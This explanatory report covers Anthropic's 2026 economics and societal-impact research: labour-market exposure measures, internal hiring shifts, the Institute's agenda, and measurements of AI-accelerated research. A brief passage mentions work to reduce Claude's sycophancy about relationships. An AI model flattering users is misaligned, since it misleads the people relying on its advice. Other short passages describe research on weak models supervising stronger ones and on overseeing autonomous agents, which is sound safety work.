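Even a successful conversation may be worth very little, because the user may never use the result. In June 2026 Anthropic found that work conversations used more computing power when their tasks resembled those of better-paid jobs, and argued that cost rises with the value of the work. But the link is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as much text. An occupation's wage is also a poor guide to the value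 of a particular answer.

Companies can judge the value of their AI use better than researchers can from chat logs. For *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic had acknowledged a related limitation in its productivity estimate, noting that the largest gains from electricity and computers came when firms changed how they worked. A count of tasks within existing jobs would miss much of the gain from such changes.

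Anthropic has answered its critics mainly by releasing data. It put the first dataset online with the February 2025 edition, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and has added to it with later editions (Anthropic, 2025). The files include totals by task and, more recently, by region. Outsiders can use different wages, redo the productivity calculation or compare countries. But the conversations are still not public, so the release helps much more with disagreements about economics than with errors in the labels.

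### The monthly survey

On 22 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the Anthropic Economic Index Survey. Each month Anthropic invites a small random group of Claude users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. Anthropic Interviewer, the version of Claude that questioned 81,000 users in December 2025, asks them how their work has changed, what they expect over the next year and what they hope the economy will look like in ten years. The group changes each month so that more people have a chance to take part.

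The survey's main advantage is that Anthropic can compare people's answers with how they use Claude. For the first results, in the June edition, Anthropic linked each of about 9,700 respondents to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions. It excluded people with fewer than five sessions, which removed those who had tried Claude but barely used it.

The respondents are even less representative of the general workforce than Claude's conversations are. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. Changing the group each month does not correct this, because every group comes from the same user base.

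Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and more than a third expected it to manage most or nearly all of their tasks. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job in that time. Respondents were more worried about others, especially junior colleagues. Most said AI had improved the speed (86%) and quality (69%) of their work, but these are their own impressions, and the controlled trials show that real savings can be much smaller.

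People who used Claude in the most automated ways were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. They were about as likely as others to say they were learning more with AI. Anthropic could not rule out that people delegated more because they were already enthusiastic. It also warned that someone could lose skills while believing they were learning.

However, Anthropic's earlier *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which accompanied the survey's launch, found that people who reported the largest speedups from AI were more worried about losing their jobs. The two findings concern different things, since a person can work much faster with Claude without handing over whole tasks. Because the new survey records both answers and usage, Anthropic could test whether the same people are both faster and more worried, and track how that changes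 from month to month.

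## Economic Research: measuring AI's effect on jobs

The Economic Index counts the tasks people bring to Claude, but it cannot show whether anyone has lost a job, which requires employment data. On 5 March 2026, six days before announcing the Institute, Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI* by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. The paper introduced a measure of how far AI has entered each occupation and compared it with US government data on unemployment and hiring.

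Earlier forecasts gave them reason to be careful. One prominent study estimated that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. Economists also still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports destroyed. Massenkoff warned in Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* that AI's effects could be just as unclear in national statistics at first. The two economists therefore wanted to settle on a method before any large effect appeared, which also makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the most striking answer afterwards.

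### Observed exposure

Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could do or speed up much of its work. Massenkoff and McCrory started from a theoretical score that Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

Tasks with a high score may still see little AI use, because of legal limits, special software or the need for a person to check the result. Authorising drug refills scores 1, for example, but the economists had never observed Claude doing it. They therefore defined observed exposure, which counts a task only if AI could speed it up in theory and people already use Claude for it at work. In simplified form:

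observed exposure = the sum, over all tasks in a job, of (share of working time × coverage)

A task's coverage is 0 unless it meets both conditions. If it does, coverage is 1 for automation and 0.5 for augmentation, the Index's two labels for how people work with Claude. A task that people do both ways falls in between. Use through the API also raises a job's exposure.

Take an invented job, an insurance clerk with four tasks:

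| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Use of Claude at work | Coverage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims in a database | 40% | 1 | automated | 1 | 40% |
| Writing to customers | 30% | 1 | augmented | 0.5 | 15% |
| Approving small payments | 20% | 0.5 | too little to count | 0 | 0% |
| Inspecting damaged cars | 10% | 0 | none | 0 | 0% |

The clerk's observed exposure is 55%. Averaging the theoretical scores by time instead gives 80%. If clerks stopped editing letters with Claude and handed that task over to it, observed exposure would rise to 70%, even if the model had not improved.

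The economists gave augmentation half weight based on what they expect to matter for jobs, not on actual job losses. A different weight would change the clerk's score and could change the ranking of occupations.

### The most exposed jobs

In theory, AI could help with 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered only 33% of tasks in the computer and mathematical group. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers were at 67%.

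About 30% of workers had an exposure of zero, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. A zero means the job's tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's data to pass the minimum, so some of these workers may well use AI.

The economists concluded that AI was far from reaching its theoretical capability. That is probably right, but the gap between 94% and 33% exaggerates the distance. If people used Claude for every suitable computing task but always worked through the tasks with it, coverage would still reach only about 50%. The measure also misses anything people do with ChatGPT or another company's model. On the other hand, the theoretical scores describe language models as they were in early 2023, so they leave out tasks that only newer models can handle.

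Shortly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, workers in the quarter most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

As a check, the economists compared their measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical score alone had no such relationship, which suggests that the usage data make the measure more informative. But the relationship is slight, and the economists noted that such projections have improved little on extending past trends. Projections also vary widely among highly exposed jobs. TechInformed pointed out that the Bureau expects employment to fall by 6% for programmers but to grow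 by 7% for medical records specialists.

### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because it most directly measures harm. A fall in job adverts for one role can be harmless if a related role is growing, but an unemployed person wants work and has not found it. They used the Current Population Survey, a government survey that asks unemployed people about their previous job.

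They then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had zero exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release. Suppose unemployment rose from 3% to 4% among exposed workers and from 4% to 4.5% among unexposed workers. The method would link the extra half a percentage point to AI and the rest to whatever was affecting everyone. In the real data, the extra rise was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

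This is strong evidence against a collapse. If employers had laid off every worker in the most exposed tenth, unemployment in the exposed quarter would have jumped from 3% to 43%. A doubling from 3% to 6%, which the economists called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", should also have been visible.

The evidence against a smaller effect is much weaker. The researchers estimate that the smallest difference they could detect is about 1 percentage point. An effect just below that limit could mean about 400,000 more unemployed people in a US labour force of roughly 170 million.

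The comparison would also miss job losses that AI caused equally in both groups. Because exposed workers are better paid and better educated, other events may affect the two groups differently. During the pandemic, for example, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who more often had to work in person.

### Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25

Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was also flat, but this could be misleading. Someone looking for a first job has no previous occupation to report, and someone who gives up looking and returns to university no longer counts as unemployed. So the economists also looked at how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month.

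The rate at which young people started jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, their rate of starting exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

The 14% figure is only just statistically significant, and because the economists ran several comparisons, it could be due to chance. They also suggested other explanations: the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to study.

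On 8 March, Anthropic corrected the chart of these hiring rates. The original had the labels of the two groups swapped, so it seemed to show young people struggling to enter the jobs that AI did not affect. The mistake does not seem to have changed the conclusion. Two days earlier, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) had already reported that the 14% drop was in exposed occupations.

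Better evidence for the slowdown comes from outside Anthropic. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16% in relative terms, after controlling for firm-wide shocks, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The result held when they excluded technology companies.

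Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. This supports Anthropic's decision to give automation more weight, though it doesn't show that augmentation should count for exactly half.

### Other economists' approaches

Axios placed the new measure in a wider debate among economists about how to track AI's effect on jobs. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked for changes in the mix of occupations, reasoning that any important restructuring would appear there, and by October 2025 had found nothing remarkable. Others have used job adverts, which may change sooner than employment but include jobs that companies never fill.

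An average may also be the wrong way to describe a job. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have studied an "O-ring" model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, every task in a job is essential, so AI might affect employment only once it has reached all of them. The invented clerk would then be fairly safe at 55%, because someone still has to inspect the cars. But if the insurer could give all inspections to one specialist, it might need far fewer clerks.

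David Autor and Neil Thompson focus on how much expertise a job's remaining tasks require after AI takes over some of them. A job may become better paid and harder to enter if AI takes over the routine tasks, but it could become worse paid and easier to enter if AI takes over the expert ones. Observed exposure gives both jobs the same score.

Massenkoff and McCrory discussed these objections and chose the average for simplicity, since they were mainly looking for large effects. That choice is reasonable for an early warning system, but the average is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to an individual programmer's or clerk's job.

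### McCrory's essay of July 2026

Four months after the merger, McCrory posted a long essay on X that drew on 18 months of his team's research. He had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* that McCrory cited an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June and roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also repeated the March comparison with newer data and found that workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate had still not fared worse than others.

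新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that adverts for software engineering jobs had recovered since May 2025 and grown faster than the average for other jobs. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, so this is some evidence against the view that AI is already eliminating their work. Adverts may still have shifted from junior to senior posts, which the total would not show.

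McCrory attributed the calm to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in O*NET includes tasks that Claude does not handle. People also have to direct complex work and catch errors, and those with more expertise get better results. He described AI as "labor-augmenting" and "skill-biased", meaning that it makes workers more productive and helps skilled workers most.

This explains why whole occupations haven't disappeared, but companies can cut staff long before that point. If AI does 90% of a job, one person can in principle do the work of ten. Whether the other nine keep their jobs depends on how much more of the product customers buy.

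McCrory accepted that young people were finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but he thought it was too early to blame AI for all of this. Since 2022 the United States had gone through its largest labour market cooling on record outside a recession, and employers were hiring and firing little. Such conditions hurt people at the start of their careers first, whether or not AI plays a part.

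He also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. 新智元 lists two signs that would count against his view: unemployment starting to rise faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere, and human expertise becoming less valuable when people work with AI agents. Outsiders can check for the first in government data, but they would probably need Anthropic's help to see the second.

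### McCrory and Amodei

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is known for some of the most pessimistic predictions about jobs. In May 2025, along with his warning about entry-level work, he said unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very poorly paid.

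Lichtenberg shows that Amodei's position has since moved back and forth. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI did 90% of a job, people might all do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. This argument relies on the Jevons paradox, the idea that total demand for something may rise when it becomes cheaper. A month later, Amodei suggested that AI might inherently cause significant and lasting job loss, and called for measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

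McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts conflict less than they appear to in headlines, because they cover different periods. McCrory's runs to July 2027 and the longest version of Amodei's runs to May 2030, so unemployment could stay low through the first date and still reach 10% by the second. Only the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, in which unemployment jumps within one year, has clearly failed.

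They disagree more seriously about what kind of technology AI is. If it were already a general substitute for workers, the most exposed workers should be losing their jobs faster than others, and McCrory finds that they aren't. But his data come from the AI that people have used so far, and Amodei is mainly talking about future AI. McCrory conceded that his findings could change if AI began to automate innovation. But according to a summary by the Australian Peregian Digital Hub, he thought that essential tasks that are hard to automate might still limit how fast people lose their jobs.

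Both agree that young people entering exposed occupations are the most vulnerable now. They also partly share the more hopeful argument that cheaper work creates new demand. But Lichtenberg noted that markets and workers need time to adjust first, and Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

Anthropic's publications cover both positions. In June, the company wrote in its economic policy framework that AI might become a general substitute for human labour (Anthropic, 2026). In September, Euronews reported on the company's scenarios for 2030 in *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). Later that month, McCrory discussed the projections at Harvard with the economist Jason Furman. In the extreme case, workers' share of national income would fall by about 15 percentage points from around 60%, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*.

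McCrory's essay shows that a senior employee can publicly contradict the chief executive's best-known prediction and keep his job; by September he was speaking as Anthropic's chief economist. But the essay is an easy test of the freedom to publish, because a company that sells AI to employers benefits when its economist finds that AI isn't putting people out of work. Amodei's warning was arguably more awkward for the company. A finding that Claude had caused large layoffs at Anthropic's customers would be a much harder test. This freedom also predates the merger, since in March McCrory and Massenkoff had already reported no rise in unemployment.

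McCrory also wants his team to influence Anthropic's products. In The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he said the team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He said he did not know if this was possible.

### Labour data in 2026

US unemployment fell from 4.4% in February to 4.2% in June and 4.1% at the time of McCrory's Harvard talk. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported in early September that several analysts saw no AI-driven surge in job losses in the latest figures. The economist Noah Smith found it extremely hard to name any occupation that AI had made obsolete, and The Economist estimated that AI had created a million American jobs.

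Newer payroll results from Brynjolfsson's group are similar for the workforce as a whole. According to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), employment had grown by around 6% since late 2022, and the most exposed occupations had grown too. This is compatible with the group's earlier finding about young workers, because an occupation can grow while employing fewer beginners.

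The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) put the unemployment rate for new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. It said AI may be part of the cause.

Official data also have problems. The Roosevelt Institute's *Our Surprisingly Resilient Economy Could Use Some Backup from Policymakers* (2026) judged in July that the job market was "probably" slightly better than a year before, with the qualifier included because the available figures still diverged. Companies' explanations for job cuts are no more reliable. Jack Dorsey's payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in February and cited AI, but critics suspected "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that were necessary anyway.

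At Harvard, McCrory suggested that AI's economic benefits might take time to appear because companies first have to reorganise their data and their work, which costs money before it brings any gain. If he is right, job losses could be delayed for the same reason, and a calm labour market in 2026 would be weaker evidence about 2028 than it seems.

### Anthropic's own workforce

In October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They thought Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. They combined staff records, AI usage, calendars, Slack messages and hiring assessments with 17 interviews.

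Junior employees made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports little change in the non-technical departments, where juniors made up about a quarter of both new hires and all staff.

These figures are shares of technical hiring, and Anthropic had tripled in size within a year. If technical hiring had also tripled, a fall from 27% to 9% would leave the number of junior hires unchanged. But there are other signs of a real cut. Adverts for junior technical posts dropped sharply after December 2025. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

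Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently, and cared less about technical specialisms. Jack Clark said in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that Anthropic was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

The researchers found that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They assumed each employee worked 40 hours a week, so the ratio means about 240 agent hours per employee each week. They counted only agents that employees directed themselves, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. Six agent hours do not replace six hours of human work, because one person can run several agents at once and each agent can start helpers whose hours also count.

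Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes per person as in December 2025, and sales staff and lawyers also got through more work. To separate AI's effect from the company's rapid growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not. Those who started went on to write much more code. The agents' code was later deleted or reversed no more often than code that people wrote themselves.

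However, the engineers chose when to start, and some may have started just as they began a large project. More code is also not necessarily more useful code. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) noticed that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Agents spent about 80% of the time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. At a normal reading speed, someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read a week's output from their agents, more than the 168 hours in a week. No one can check all of it, so the similar deletion rates may partly reflect errors that no one has found yet.

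Employees' "meta-work", managing agents instead of doing the work themselves, grew from 10% to 22% of their sessions. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

That pressure is one reason to doubt that Anthropic's experience applies to other employers. Its staff have early access to its models, and its revenue has grown quickly enough that it can find new work for people whose tasks disappear. For example, when Claude took over writing short texts for the website, the product design team that had written them moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A company with flat sales might have let them go. Anthropic released only totals and charts, so outsiders cannot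 repeat the analysis.

Still, this is less flattering to Anthropic than the July essay, because the company documented its own retreat from hiring beginners. Hochstein called the trend "unsurprising and depressing", since an industry that stops training junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Each company can save money by leaving the training to others, but they can't all do so for long.

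Anthropic interviewed 58 other companies in November for *Working with AI* and heard about a similar pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring. All of the companies were Claude customers, and interviews cannot show how common this pattern is elsewhere.

If AI mainly affects jobs in this way, the economists' chosen outcome, unemployment by previous occupation, is poorly suited to detecting the effect. It works well for a programmer who loses a job but badly for a graduate who never gets one. In March, Massenkoff and McCrory had suggested addressing this by following recent graduates by field of study. The data would then include a computer science graduate working in a café, even though the government counts that person as employed.

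## What the merger changed in the teams' work

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May, two months after the merger. One of its questions is how people will become experts if AI takes over the tasks that used to train them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that beginners made up a shrinking share of its technical hires.

### The agenda of May 2026

The agenda covers 35 topics in four areas.

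| Area | Topics | Team | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic diffusion | 12 | Economic Research | Who adopts AI, and who gains from it? |
| Threats and resilience | 6 | Frontier Red Team | Does AI help attackers more than defenders? |
| AI systems in the wild | 11 | Societal Impacts | What happens to people's beliefs when many of them consult the same few models? |
| AI-driven R&D | 6 | none named | How can anyone measure the speed of AI research? |

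Anthropic mentioned the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts by name. It did not name the economists' team, but it based their area on the Economic Index.

In these three areas, Anthropic mostly wrote down what the teams were already doing. Since May, the teams have published work on several of the topics, including the values Claude expresses, ways for outsiders to study real AI use, and agents that trade for people. They had started all three lines of work before the merger.

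Some of the questions were new. During the Cold War the American president had a hotline to the Kremlin for nuclear emergencies, and the Institute wants to know what the equivalent would be for an AI crisis, perhaps between a company and a government. It also wants to know whether AI companies could control how fast AI spreads through each industry, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, it was new for an AI lab to consider such economic controls on its own technology. The Institute also asks whether naval law on abandoned ships could be a model for AI agents that run without human oversight.

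None of these three questions depends much on private data. Anthropic justifies doing the research itself by saying it can see things outsiders can't. That is a strong reason for it to study Claude conversations but a weak one for it to study naval law, which a law school with no product to sell could study just as well.

Anthropic also promised to share three kinds of information. The first was more detailed and more frequent data from the Economic Index. The June edition added daily sampling, but no newer edition had appeared by early December. The second was research on the parts of society that most need protection against AI-enabled attacks. The Frontier Red Team's work on open-source software probably comes closest to that. The third was more detail on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research.

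### AI that does AI research

The promise about Anthropic's own research falls under the only area that did not grow out of an earlier team. That area's main subject is recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to Axios, Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

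It is unclear who works on this. The group forecasting AI progress, which Anthropic announced in March, would be a natural fit, but the company has not said so in the agenda. The most important publication so far is *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro. It came out on 4 June and contained internal figures that Anthropic had not reported before. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

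Other figures were about research. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

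Anthropic thinks the main thing people still do better than Claude is choosing what to work on. To test this, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the test only used moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. The improvement between models is more informative, although it depends on Claude's marking.

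The most quoted figure, eight times as much code, is the least informative about the speed of research. Anthropic itself said it almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. If an engineer spends half the day writing code and that half becomes eight times as fast, but the other half takes as long as before, total output rises by less than 80%. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and earlier research by METR had found that people are bad at judging such gains.

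Reactions to the report were mixed. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick as seeing "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in it. Scientific American highlighted the report's most political passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) added that the company planned to talk to lawmakers about the subject. In March, Anthropic had given the Institute open questions and left the company's policy positions to another team, but in this report the Institute was already taking a position.

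In September the Institute posted Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on its website. It proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and what a company uses its computing power for. Anthropic included its current figures for all three. The paper directly answers the agenda's question about measuring the speed of research, and is probably the clearest example of work the teams were not doing before the merger.

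The area also covers AI's use in other sciences, and the economists, an older team, have done some of this work. They analysed 207,000 research sessions to find out how scientists use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Economics* page.

### What Anthropic added

Several other projects have started since March, but not all of them belong to the Institute.

| Addition | Announced in 2026 | Who is responsible |
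|---|---|---|
| Work on AI and the rule of law | March | the Institute |
| Forecasting AI progress | March | the Institute |
| Small analytical staff | March | the Institute |
| Four-month funded fellowships | May | Anthropic, with mentors from the Institute |
| Economic Policy Framework | June | Anthropic |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | July | Anthropic |
| Economic scenarios for 2030 | September | the Economics team |

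The work on the rule of law is hard to trace. The agenda has no separate area for it, although several legal questions appear under "AI systems in the wild". Botvinick, whom Anthropic hired to lead this work, co-wrote the July study of Claude's values, which has little to do with law.

In June Anthropic published a policy framework for the US government, with three tiers of recommendations based on how badly AI disrupts the job market. At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic wants every American to have an investment account, perhaps partly funded with shares in AI companies. It also proposes temporary payments to people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. At around 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state. The highest tier is for an economy in which most people can no longer earn an income from work.

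Once disruption reaches the 10% level, Anthropic would support rules on how fast companies can replace workers, if every company has to follow them. By then, about 10 million more Americans would be unemployed than in the autumn of 2026. Unemployment is also a poor trigger if AI mainly stops graduates from getting their first job, as the economists' own research suggests. Anthropic partly allows for this by advising governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation too.

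The framework cites Massenkoff and McCrory's paper on exposure and two papers that Korinek co-wrote, so it clearly drew on the economists' research. But Anthropic issued the framework under its own name, which roughly fits the division of work it announced in March.

In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic set aside $200 million for outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects. Possible projects include guaranteed jobs, long-term basic income, and apprenticeships for professions in which AI does the junior work. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, enough for roughly seven to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits can apply, but individuals can't.

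The fund grew out of the Economic Futures Program of June 2025, so it is not purely a result of the merger. Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants and decided to make fewer, larger ones. The fund could produce the most independent evidence of anything in the table, because outsiders will do the research and Anthropic wants them to share their findings early. But Anthropic chooses the projects, and an economist who hopes for a grant of this size has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

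The economists modeled scenarios for growth, jobs and wages in 2030. Their model is also an online tool, where readers can enter their own predictions and compare them with those of more than 10,000 Americans.

### Three teams, still separate

On 1 December, Anthropic's research page still listed Economics, the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts separately, alongside Alignment, Interpretability, Engineering and Science, and did not group the three under the Institute. The Economics page links to the Institute, but the mission statements on the other two teams' pages don't mention it. All three teams probably still belong to the Institute, since Anthropic has not announced that any has left, but the clearest evidence of their membership dates from the spring.

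The pages don't name the teams' leaders either. Before the merger, Graham led the Frontier Red Team, Ganguli led Societal Impacts and McCrory led the economists. McCrory was still speaking as chief economist in September. Clark leads the Institute.

The only known headcount is about 30, which Field reported at the launch. If the Institute doubles every year, as Clark expected, it will have about 60 people by March 2027. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000 in November, so 60 people would be about 1% of the company. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so the Institute could double and still become a smaller part of it.

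Anthropic's description of the teams has changed more than their structure. In July 2026, Anthropic still said that Societal Impacts explored how AI is used in the real world and worked closely with the policy and safeguards teams. By November, it said that the team used its findings to improve Claude by changing the model's behaviour, creating new tests and making products better. The team's members had told Field in 2025 that they wanted their findings to be used this way.

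The Frontier Red Team's description also changed. In July it listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, but by November "national security" had replaced biosecurity. The new term could be a broader label that includes biology. The change also fits the team's 2026 publications, which are mostly about computer security.

### From findings to decisions

Anthropic wrote in the agenda that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes." Its two examples were releasing the Economic Index, which contains data the company might otherwise have kept private, and using research on cyber threats in Project Glasswing. Both show that research can affect what the company does, but not that the merger made this easier. The Index was already a year old in March, and the Frontier Red Team's findings had affected releases since at least Claude Opus 4.

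Societal Impacts wrote training data to make Claude less sycophantic about relationships. This is a better example because the team helped change a model's behaviour and published the result after the merger, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

The link to the Long-Term Benefit Trust is new. Anthropic developed the Institute's agenda with the trustees and expects its work to become increasingly important to them. In principle, a worrying finding could now reach trustees who have the power to act on it and no financial reason to ignore it.

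The Trust may not be able to do much with such a finding. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the founders, including Clark, can overrule it with the employees' support. Anthropic also did not say in the agenda whether the trustees would see findings the company decided not to publish, for which a separate route would matter most.

### Clark's answers on independence

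At the launch, Field asked Clark whether Anthropic could afford long-term research while its dispute with the Pentagon threatened its income. Clark said he had "no concerns" because "people tend to buy trust." Anthropic had always seen its safety work, including reporting on its systems' safety, as a source of profit and not just a cost.

This answer is reassuring about the budget but less so about independence. If Anthropic funds research because it builds customers' trust in the company, the hardest studies to justify are those that would reduce that trust.

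The Institute has no guaranteed share of Anthropic's computing power. Apart from the resources for training frontier models, the company allocates computing power week by week according to "what seems most important." Clark did not expect this to cause conflicts. The lack of a guaranteed share probably doesn't matter much for Clio's sorting of conversations, which needs little computing power. Testing the strongest models, or running experiments on AI that does research, needs far more, and the company could delay such a study for a few weeks at a time without ever formally refusing it.

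Field also asked what would happen if the Institute's findings made Anthropic look bad. Clark said that the co-founders had similar values about public disclosure and that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could pursue goals other than profit. He and Amodei had talked about it the week before and agreed that transparency was important even if it caused bad publicity.

Clark was describing the founders' attitudes, which can change, and he did not mention any rule that would protect a researcher whose findings the company disliked. The three outside groups that studied Claude conversations in the pilot had firmer terms, because their agreement limited the grounds on which Anthropic could ask for changes. Anthropic has not publicized any similar rights for the Institute's own staff.

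They have still published some results that were unflattering to Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues documented the decline in junior hiring, and Societal Impacts reported that users felt slightly less capable on average after six months. Neither finding threatened Anthropic's main business. The speed of its AI research is a more sensitive subject because it matters to competitors and to governments that might want to regulate it.

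### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied that subject inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

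| METR's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of the score since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |
| Share of the current acceleration caused by AI | perhaps 80% |

METR made clear that the last figure is a guess. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

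METR's estimate is more useful than the Institute's figures from June because it measures how fast the models improve, rather than how much code people produce. It also surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The Institute's June report had evidently not convinced them.

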